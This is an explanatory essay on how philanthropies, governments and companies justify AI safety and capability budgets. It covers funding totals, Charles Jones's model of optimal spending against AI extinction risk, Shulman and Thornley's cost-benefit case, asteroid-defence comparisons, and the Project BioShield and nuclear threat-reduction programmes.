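# How funders justify spending on AI safety and AI capability

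## Who pays for AI safety and AI capability, and two ways to argue for a budget

AI funding has two broad purposes, capability and safety. Capability spending goes toward making AI systems able to do more, or building and deploying them at larger scale. It pays for chips, data centres, electricity and research staff. Safety spending goes toward preventing AI systems from causing harm, for instance by testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Funders draw the boundary in different places, and much work could count as either.

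Philanthropies, governments and companies all pay for AI safety and AI capability. Philanthropies give away private fortunes and answer to few people besides their donors. Governments spend tax revenue and have to defend it to a legislature. Companies spend what they earn or what they raise from investors who expect a return. These categories overlap. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a nonprofit that makes safety grants and owns a large stake in OpenAI, a leading developer of AI models. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Microsoft, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic among the backers of a research fund of over £27m at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

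### How large each side is

Manifund, a platform for public grant-making, keeps a running list of thirteen funders of AI safety. Together they gave about $566m in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85bn in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because more than half of it is $1bn that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder on the list, has allocated to catastrophic risks of every kind, and several other rows are Manifund's own estimates. Money that passes from one listed funder to another is counted twice, although Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to matter. The list covers only grant-makers, so it leaves out government budgets, the safety teams inside AI companies, and some large gifts in kind, such as the computing time, "valued at $250 million" over five years, that the chip maker Nvidia has promised to British safety and security research.

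A stricter definition of safety gives a much smaller total. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forum model of future giving, implies about $217m for 2025, well under half of Manifund's sum. Manifund (2026) also warns, on the page describing Trace, its larger database of grants, that AI assigned most of the cause areas and may have got some wrong.

Government spending on AI safety is harder to add up because it is bundled with other spending. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI package of over £700m. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, counts over £415m of this as AI security, including £120m for the AI Security Institute, £165m for biosecurity and £130m for two cyber-defence projects. Much of this pays for defences against people who misuse AI, and the new biosecurity laboratory will itself use AI to detect and track biological threats, according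 to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Funders could reasonably classify that laboratory as either safety or capability spending. techUK also gives no years for most of the sums, so the £415m cannot be treated as an annual budget.

It is unclear whether governments or philanthropies spend more on AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which draws on a dataset of research and grants, reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. If that was right, philanthropies' planned giving for 2026 may have reversed it.

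The best count for the United States covers all AI spending, without separating safety from capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts federal spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4bn between 2013 and 2024, compared with $285.9bn of private investment in 2025 alone. Federal spending was about $5.9bn in 2024, so the yearly ratio of private investment to federal spending is closer to fifty to one. Much larger federal figures usually measure something other than spending. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) gives a potential value of $90.7bn for the Defense Department's AI contracts, which is the most the department may buy over the life of those contracts. The equivalent Brookings figure for 2024 was $4.3bn, while Stanford HAI's records show that the department committed only about $600m through AI contracts and similar agreements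 that year.

Company spending dwarfs all of this. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet may put as much as $740bn into capital investment in 2026, most of it for chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Other totals for the industry differ wildly, and the reason is nearly always the definition:

- Global corporate investment in AI came to $581.7bn in 2025, of which $344.7bn was private investment, in the Stanford figures that Oninvest's *Who will be out of work and how much money is in AI* reports. The larger number includes mergers and acquisitions, where the buyer's money may go to a firm's old shareholders and build nothing.
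- The consultancy McKinsey, in a narrower category of "AI infrastructure and model architectures", found $145bn for 2025. Its $769bn for 2026 simply doubles the first half of the year, as The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) explains.
- Counts of outside investment in privately held AI companies omit internal research, capital spending, government money and every listed company, as Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) makes plain about one such series.

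Adding these totals would be a mistake because the same dollar can appear in them up to three times. For example, a cloud company invests in an AI start-up, the start-up pays the cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends that money on a new data centre.

The four companies' $740bn is about 400 times the philanthropies' $1.85bn. The ratio would be nearer 300 if the whole British security package were counted as a single year's money, and almost 600 if Coefficient Giving were counted at what it gave in 2025. The largest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing to conclude that this spending looks like "a rounding error" next to capability spending, but an opinion column is weak evidence for a figure. Even if the companies' safety teams cost ten times what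 all the listed philanthropies plan to give, capability spending would still be more than thirty times larger.

A gap of this size doesn't show how much anyone should spend. A smoke alarm costs a small fraction of what a house costs, but an argument that households need more alarms has to be based on fires and the price of alarms, not on that ratio.

### Threat reduction and incremental cost

A threat-reduction justification is an argument that spending will make a specific harm less likely or less severe. An incremental-cost justification is an argument for funding the extra cost, called the incremental cost, of adding something to what people already pay for or would pay for anyway.

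The threat-reduction justification is about benefit and the incremental-cost justification is about cost, so a funder can consistently use both. Neither is enough alone. A funder could justify almost any budget by citing a sufficiently frightening threat, because the size of a danger does not show how much a given payment would reduce it. A careful costing can show that a new laboratory needs £100m, but not whether the laboratory is worth funding.

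The British package combines the two arguments. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government argued that the country would realise the economic gains from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses were "resilient to cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The Budget, as reproduced in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), added that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely deployed. These threat-reduction claims give a reason to spend more, but they would have supported £60m or £240m as well as the £120m that the AI Security Institute received. That sum was an "additional" amount, on top of the institute's existing funding.

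A funder can cite one set of threats to justify spending on both safety and capability, as the British government did. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in the same HM Treasury statement that staying ahead of cyber and biological threats also meant building more critical technology at home, and the package accordingly funds chip design and British AI firms.

The word "incremental" causes trouble of its own, because budget arguments use it for three different quantities.

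Incremental cost is the cost over a baseline, which is what would happen, and what people would spend, without the funding. If a developer would spend $6m on basic tests anyway, and a stricter set costs $9m, the incremental cost of the stricter tests is $3m. Environmental funds use this reasoning when they offer to pay only for the part of a project that benefits the whole world.

**An increase on last year's budget.** This argument starts from the budget base, which is last year's funding. An office that had $20m last year and now wants $30m is asking for an increment of $10m. Anyone can look up the budget base in the accounts, but the baseline is a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. The two can differ widely. If the office's original grant was about to expire and no one else would have paid, its baseline is zero, but its budget base is still $20m.

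One way to argue for a budget is to work out the extra cost of a single safeguard, such as a second containment wall or a filter on a model's answers. An engineer compares that cost with the risk the safeguard removes, regardless of last year's budget.

When a minister announces "additional" money, it normally means more than last year's budget, but sometimes it doesn't mean even that. techUK welcomed new money for AI security and cyber defence in the British Budget but noted that the funds for quantum technology were repackaged existing money. Moving money between budget headings can look like an increase under the heading that receives it, even though total government spending does not rise.

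### An invented example: the testing office

The numbers in this example are made up. A government spends $20m a year on an office that tests AI models. Even with this office, there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $10bn. The expected loss (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) is therefore $100m a year. The director asks for another $10m, which would cut the yearly chance to 0.9%.

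Using the threat-reduction justification, the director might tell the finance ministry that the country faces an expected loss of $100m a year and that $10m is a small price beside it. Both statements are true, but the comparison is wrong because the extra $10m would remove only a tenth of that loss. Using the incremental-cost justification, the director would show that the present tests cost $20m and that the staff and computing for the new ones would add $10m to what the office would spend anyway. The ministry can audit that claim line by line, but the audit won't show how much the new tests are worth.

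The ministry needs to know the marginal benefit, which is the benefit of the next unit of spending. A fall from 1% to 0.9% is a tenth of a percentage point, or $10m out of $10bn. The addition also costs $10m, so it breaks even.

The office's average record can hide this. Suppose that with no office at all the chance would be 1.5%.

| Yearly budget | Yearly chance of the accident | Expected loss | Cost of this step | Loss avoided by this step |
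|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | $150m | – | – |
| $20m | 1.0% | $100m | $20m | $50m |
| $30m | 0.9% | $90m | $10m | $10m |

The existing office returns $2.50 for each dollar. The enlarged office would avoid $60m of expected loss for $30m, an average of $2.00 per dollar. The director could honestly report that average, even though the last $10m would return only $1.00 per dollar. A smaller request might serve the country better. If the first $5m of the addition cut the chance by 0.07 of a percentage point and the second $5m cut it by only 0.03, the first half would be worth $7m and the second $3m. The ministry should then grant only the first $5m, because the second would return less than it cost.

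A 1% yearly chance means one accident in 100 years on average, and a 0.9% chance means one in about 111. Nobody could detect that difference by counting years without an accident, so the estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction has to come from expert judgment or from a model of how accidents happen. If the true reduction is half as large, the addition returns fifty cents on the dollar, and if it is twice as large, it returns two dollars.

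The $10bn figure also has to be justified, and when the harm is deaths, governments commonly use the value of a statistical life. This is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, and economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10m, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10m. Economists often infer such figures from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The figure is a price for small risks spread over many people, not a measure of what any known person's life is worth. At $10m per death, an accident that killed a thousand people would count as a $10bn loss before any damage to property. A government that used $5m would count the same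 deaths as a $5bn loss, and the director's request would no longer break even.

The last term is additionality, the extent to which funding causes something that would not otherwise have happened. If the companies that build the models would have paid for the new tests themselves, the chance falls to 0.9% with or without the director's $10m, and the public money saves the companies money without improving safety. Donors to AI safety face the same problem with each other, since each may hold back in the hope that someone else will pay, so some attach conditions to their funding. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds a great deal of safety work, offered $10m to the first round of a new grant-making scheme called Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders put in $10m too. The condition gives other funders a reason to contribute, but it doesn't show whether their $10m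 would otherwise have gone unspent or to a different safety project.

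## Setting a safety budget from the size of the expected loss

The director of the invented testing office had to show how much expected loss the next $10m would remove. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the same question to a whole economy, asking how much of its yearly income a country should give up to make human extinction by AI less likely. The paper is a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume on the economics of AI.

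### From Covid to $100,000 a person

Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19. The United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade or two at least that high, so Jones thinks spending a similar share of GDP on AI safety could be worthwhile.

The comparison shows that a rich country will bear a large cost to avoid deaths. It is a poor guide to how much a country should spend, because nobody arrived at 4% by weighing costs against lives. Jones concedes this in the March 2025 draft of the paper (Version 0.5) and adds that the pandemic was short. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid Covid entirely, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

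A second argument starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at roughly $10m. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but the money would protect decades of remaining life, and a country could spread the cost over the years before the danger arrives. Over twenty years the cost would be $5,000 per person a year, and the published chapter accordingly suggests that the risk could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment".

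That condition matters because the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk. A programme that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth $10,000 a person.

### The model

To bring effectiveness in, Jones imagines one representative person who divides a fixed income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of the first period AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the danger never returns. More spending lowers the chance of extinction and leaves less to consume in the meantime. The best budget satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

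u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Here u′(c) is the satisfaction that one more dollar of consumption would bring today. δ(x) is the chance of extinction when spending is x, so −δ′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar lowers that chance. V is the value of a survivor's remaining life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. In words, the person should keep spending on protection until the last dollar does no more good there than it would as consumption.

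Jones rearranges the condition to give the share of GDP, s, that should go on reducing the risk:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

In this version, effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1% (an elasticity). The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life valued at $10m is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. Multiplying these by 180 gives spending of 1.8% of GDP.

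For a fuller answer he needs to say how risk responds to spending at every level. He assumes that some of the risk is beyond the reach of any budget and that the rest shrinks exponentially:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could eliminate. The constant k (Jones writes it αN) depends on the length of the dangerous period and on how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country devoted one whole year's GDP to the task. Version 0.5 uses these values:

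| Assumption | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Length of the dangerous period (T) | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m–$15m |

The main case works out as follows. With T at ten years and ξ at one half, k is 10 × 0.693, or 6.93. The typical person is 40 and has about forty years to live, but the danger arrives ten years from now, when thirty of them remain. Three quarters of 180 is 135, and discounting at about 1% a year for ten years reduces that to about 122. Jones also assumes that giving up consumption hurts more the less of it is left, which adds a factor of (1 − s)². The condition becomes

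e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)² = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

With no spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23, so by this equation the first dollar returns more than four times its cost. The two sides are equal, at about 3.0, when s is 15.8%. Jones's answer in the main case is therefore to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

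Changing a single assumption alters the best budget considerably. Halving the initial risk, or halving the value of a life, cuts it to 8.3% of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%. Better technology can also lower the best budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the budget drops to 12.5%, because the country reaches a safer position sooner.

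### When the best budget is zero

Jones's rule of thumb is that the best safety budget is zero when ξ × T × WTP is less than one, because even the first dollar would cost more than it returns. WTP, or willingness to pay, is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case it is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If any one of the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%.

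Because nobody knows the true values, Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

The 8.1% is an average of the budgets that would each be best if the funder knew the true risk and effectiveness. A real funder knows neither and has to choose one budget. To find the best one, the funder would average the costs and benefits of each possible budget across the possible values of risk and effectiveness, and the answer may not be 8.1%.

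### Counting ten years of cost

The main case also has an accounting problem. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that under his assumptions, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. In the model, a life ten years from now has a present value of about $6.8m, so that reduction is worth about $17,000 per person. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the spending would cost five times what it returns. Yet the main case calls for spending more than one and a half times a year's GDP over the decade.

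The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Version 0.5 measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it treats a whole ten-year period as one unit when calculating how much risk the spending removes. The equation therefore includes the cost of one year of spending but the risk reduction from ten. Counting all ten years of cost reduces the 4.23 to 0.42, so the first dollar returns only 42 cents and the best budget in the main case is zero. Most simulation runs would also give zero.

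A larger risk would again justify a large budget. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk over the decade were 5%, the corrected equation would give a budget of 8.3% of GDP a year. The simpler argument from $100,000 a person doesn't need that correction, because it spreads one sum over the years, but it assumes that the money removes the entire risk.

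Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reported the uncorrected average of slightly more than 8%, along with Jones's view that the best budget is at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310bn a year. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones said, only that it is far above current spending. On the corrected arithmetic, even that weaker claim holds only if the risk is well above 1% or spending works much better than the main case assumes.

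### An ordinary cost-benefit test

A government can act without first finding the best possible budget, by checking whether the benefits of a list of proposals exceed their costs. Shulman and Thornley do this for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and conclude that the government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

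Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often say that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley also favor much more spending to reduce the risk, but they object that a government acting on that premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They argue that preventing the deaths of people alive today is enough to justify the extra spending.

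Their calculation begins with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

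They then list measures that would cost less than $400bn over ten years and that they think would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7m a life, the bottom of the range that the US transport department uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even if every cost came at the start and every benefit came ten years later, discounting at 7% a year would leave a benefit of $646bn. About four fifths of the life-years would go to Americans alive now, so the benefit to them alone would be about $517bn.

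The authors chose low values for most of the inputs. With a central value of life, a 3% discount rate and their own best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. Only the size of the reduction is poorly supported. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours in 2025, varying in whatever we are unsure about, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. They call this "a low bar", and perhaps it is, but the thought experiment restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. The package breaks even at about one world in 1,600, so the conclusion would still hold if the claim were somewhat too high, but not if it were ten times too high.

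AI safety and governance get up to $10bn of the package's roughly $320bn in itemised costs, while more than nine tenths of the total goes to biosecurity. By the same arithmetic, that $10bn would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000, or roughly 1/700 of the assumed AI risk. This test is much easier to meet than Jones's, and it supports a much smaller budget.

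This argument also justifies less new spending than it once did. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100m a year. The philanthropies on Manifund's list expect to give about $1.85bn in 2026, and although not all of that is for AI, AI safety may already receive about as much as the $1bn a year that the package sets aside for it. A funder would need evidence of what another $1bn would do to justify spending it.

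Shulman and Thornley explain why that evidence could look worse than the evidence for the first billion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than a thousand people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research might halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the combined risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point at the same cost.

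### Where the probability comes from

Both calculations need a probability for something that has never happened. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who was speaking for himself, questioned the survey behind Jones's figure. He said that people tend to report moderate numbers for very small chances, give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind, and answer differently when the wording changes. He also cited critics who think that the survey's sponsors and questions leaned towards alarm.

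Shulman and Thornley admit that machine learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey were implausibly sensitive to minor changes of wording. They reply that a precise probability is often unnecessary, because their argument holds as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This is a fair answer for their own package, since even if the danger were a tenth as large, the AI measures would need to remove only about one-seventieth of it to justify their cost. The reply helps Jones less, because a tenfold fall in the risk reduces the recommended spending to zero even in his uncorrected main case.

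Lashkari suggested that a cautious planner who doesn't trust any single probability could instead draw up a set of plausible ones and choose the budget that does best under the worst of them. This favours spending if the spending works. But sceptics and pessimists would still disagree about which probabilities to include.

### Whether money can buy the reduction

There is less evidence on effectiveness than on risk, with not even a survey to draw on. Jones's rough calculation needs a figure for how far the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and he calls 0.01 "plausible" without citing any data. In slides from July 2025, he used 0.1 instead and lowered the risk from 1% to 0.1%. These changes cancel out, so the answer is again 1.8% of GDP. In January 2025, in Version 0.2, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% was "likely optimal", but by March he had weakened this to "could be optimal".

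A large expected loss also does not show that worthwhile projects exist. An asteroid too large for any rocket to move would carry an enormous expected loss, but it would not justify spending on rockets. One commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, whose title claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The commenter also pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making the danger worse. If some safety work raises the risk, its effectiveness is negative. Jones's formula does not allow for this because it assumes that more spending never does harm.

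The formula also makes the first dollar the most productive. This is realistic if good projects are already waiting for funding, but less so if early money goes to training researchers or finding out which methods work, because the benefit then comes only later.

Jones reports that the best budget is zero in some cases, where the risk is low or spending can do little about it. He also describes $100bn a year, a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. That is far below the average budget his results support, but it is still more than fifty times what the listed philanthropies plan to give in 2026. A funder who doubted that the field could absorb so much could start with the best available projects and stop when the next one failed a cost-benefit test. The funder would need an estimate for each project, which a national total does not provide.

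Lashkari also pointed out that most proposals for reducing AI risk affect how people develop AI, so a country cannot easily choose a safety budget while holding development fixed. For example, a rule that delays a model for testing might cost little in salaries but a great deal in lost sales, and Jones's model does not include lost sales.

### Future people and losses without limit

Jones's main case gives no weight to future generations. When he counts one future generation as large as the present one, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the best budget in Version 0.5 rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Many longtermists would count vastly more people, which would raise the budget further.

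The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the value they assign to preventing extinction. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and found that pessimism about the risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because surviving this century is worth less if the next is just as dangerous. Humanity would last about five centuries on average if the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, and about a hundred if it were 1%. Raising the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point therefore secures only a twentieth as much future at the 20% risk as at the 1% risk.

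A pessimist can answer that the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing, an idea known as the time of perils. That is a factual claim about later centuries and needs its own evidence. Jones similarly assumes that the danger occurs only once, but his results hardly depend on this because he counts only people now alive. A risk of 20% a century is about 2.2% a decade, so later dangers on that scale would reduce the expected remaining life of someone with thirty years left by only a few per cent. Thorstad's objection therefore seriously weakens arguments that rest on the far future but barely affects those of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley.

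An expected loss may also have no upper limit, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman raised in 2009 when writing about climate change. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a 0.5% chance of a $2 trillion one, a 0.25% chance of a $4 trillion one, and so on without end. Each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss. The total depends on where the analyst stops counting, so a budget based on it could be as large as anyone liked.

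Both papers avoid this by capping the loss. The worst outcome for the present generation is that everyone dies, which at $10m a person is a very large but finite loss. Where to set the cap is a choice, and counting future generations raises it. Shulman and Thornley propose letting citizens decide how much to raise it. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend up to $1.65bn a year on projects that do little for people alive now, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

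Some people may also doubt that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Lashkari raised this question, as did the economist Judith Chevalier in *Comment on "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), a chapter in the same NBER volume as Jones's paper. Chevalier looked for an answer in how much governments have spent to prevent another danger that could kill everyone.

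### Asteroids, where the hazard has a known frequency

Astronomers can count asteroids, measure their orbits and estimate how often one of a given size will hit the Earth. In 2003 a NASA team used such estimates to compare the costs and benefits of searching for smaller objects. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, although at first it provided little money.

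The comment *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) gives the yearly chance of an asteroid impact causing mass casualties in one region as about one in 20,000, and of one that might bring down civilisation as about one in 700,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so roughly one in fifty regional impacts would strike it. Adding the two dangers gives a yearly chance of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid devastates the country.

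NASA began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 its DART mission tested the method by changing the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier guesses that the whole effort has halved the danger. If so, it lowers each American's risk of death over ten years by about 12 in a million, which across 340 million people is about 4,000 expected lives saved. Chevalier puts the cost, generously, at $3bn. That is about $0.75m per life, a tenth of the $7.5m that Jones's method would use.

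Because the frequency of asteroid impacts is known, there is less to dispute about the risk. Astronomers can also calculate a new object's chance of impact and revise it as observations come in, so funders don't need to rely on surveys of expert opinion. The estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked at 3% in February 2025 before further tracking ruled out the threat. It remains uncertain how far the spending has reduced the danger, although DART provided one physical test by deflecting an asteroid. AI safety has no comparable way to calculate the risk and no comparable test of whether it can be reduced.

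Pandemics lie between the two. Shulman and Thornley note that outbreaks as bad as Covid have occurred about once a century, and that Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32bn a year. This estimate supports most of their biosecurity budget without a forecast of an unprecedented event, but it does not support the AI part of their budget.

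Even with better data, governments spend less on asteroid defence than the value of a statistical life implies. They may be spending too little. Chevalier suggests that the public has trouble judging very small probabilities, although surveys show wide support for asteroid defence. Alternatively, people may value protection from extinction at less than the sum of the values of the individual lives. If $0.75m were also the right value for AI, even Jones's uncorrected main case would give a budget of zero.

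Chevalier's other explanation is about who benefits. A person who stayed at home during the pandemic lowered their own risk most of all, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States does, and most other countries spend almost nothing. Unlike with asteroids, a country that ignores the danger from AI can also profit by building the technology faster. Shulman and Thornley argue that a measure costing $1 trillion that cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worth buying for a group of countries that agreed to share the cost.

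## Releasing money only against a named threat

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, needed a probability for a disaster that has never happened. A legislature can avoid this by setting money aside and forbidding anyone to spend it until a particular official certifies a particular threat. The official has to state that the threat is serious enough to qualify, but doesn't have to estimate how likely it is. This is the strictest kind of threat-reduction justification, because a general sense of danger isn't enough to release the money.

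### Project BioShield

The United States tried this after 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people. The government wanted drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, but companies had little reason to develop them, because hardly anyone would buy them unless an attack came. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 allowed the government to guarantee a market by agreeing to buy products that were still years from completion. The purchase followed a fixed procedure:

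1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the health secretary and other agencies, determines that a particular agent, such as anthrax, is a "material threat" to the American population.
2. The health secretary decides whether the country needs a countermeasure against it.
3. The health secretary checks that the product is close enough to use. Under the U.S. Code, it must have a licence, an emergency authorisation, or enough research behind it to suggest that it will qualify for a licence within ten years. The original limit was eight.
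4. The two secretaries recommend a purchase, and under the 2004 act the president had to approve it.
5. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signs a contract and, under the original terms, pays almost nothing until the company delivers.

The company that sells the vaccine therefore has no part in certifying the threat. But the certification did not determine the size of the fund. Congress appropriated the $5.6bn in the autumn of 2003, according to HHS's *Project BioShield Annual Report to Congress*, before the act that created the procedure became law in July 2004. A material threat determination is also a yes-or-no finding, so it makes both anthrax and smallpox eligible for money but gives no way to divide the money between them.

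HHS awarded the first contract in November 2004, promising VaxGen, a small biotechnology firm, $877.5m for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, or $11.70 a dose. At $10m per life, a working vaccine would have justified that price by saving 88 lives in expectation, far fewer than an anthrax release over a city could kill.

VaxGen never delivered the vaccine. The contract required the company to start a phase 2 trial, a mid-stage test in people, by 18 December 2006. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubted that the vaccine was stable and refused to let the trial begin, and HHS cancelled the contract on 19 December (CIDRAP News, *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*, 2006). Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, traced the failure to three causes in *Project BioShield* (2007). HHS had awarded the contract while VaxGen was at an early stage and had not dealt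 with many critical manufacturing problems. VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks in accepting the terms. Neither side knew at the outset what data the FDA would need to allow emergency use.

Paying only on delivery protected public money. The cancelled contract made up more than a third of the $2.331bn that HHS had awarded by then, and its cancellation left about $4.064bn for purchases up to 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. But the same rule may have made failure more likely. Seven months before the cancellation, Keith Rhodes of GAO complained in testimony that the contract allowed little room for delay and put the financial burden entirely on the contractor, as Government Executive reported in *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited* (2006). A large drug company with commercially safer products to sell had little reason to accept such terms.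 The government also lost two years that it could not recover.

On the day HHS cancelled the contract, President Bush signed a law meant to rescue the programme. The law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to support products during development, and it let HHS pay companies as they reached milestones. BARDA's *CBRN Medical Countermeasures Stockpile Building Programs* later listed 17 products in the national stockpile against six threats. By around 2013 HHS had committed about $3.309bn, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, the government still had no countermeasure for many of the agents it ranked as most dangerous, even though certification had identified those gaps.

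The restriction on the money didn't hold completely either. Congress moved some of the fund to pandemic influenza, basic research and the development of earlier-stage products, according to a later Congressional Research Service report with the same main title, *Project BioShield*. Those may have been better uses, since influenza recurs whether or not anyone certifies it as a threat, and basic research can help against agents that nobody has yet named. But each transfer weakened the promise of a guaranteed market, which was meant to attract companies.

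### Counting warheads

Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, the president had to certify the countries receiving help rather than the threat, which was already obvious. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory, and Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling them. The president had to confirm that each recipient was committed to goals such as complying with arms control agreements. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify Russia, and new projects stalled until Congress allowed a waiver, even though the threat from unsecured weapons had not diminished.

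The programme reported its results as a running tally, which by about 2012 listed more than 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated and some 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed, along with bombers, submarines and missile silos. Few security programmes can report such concrete results. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, the missile is hard to reassemble, and Congress can calculate the cost per missile.

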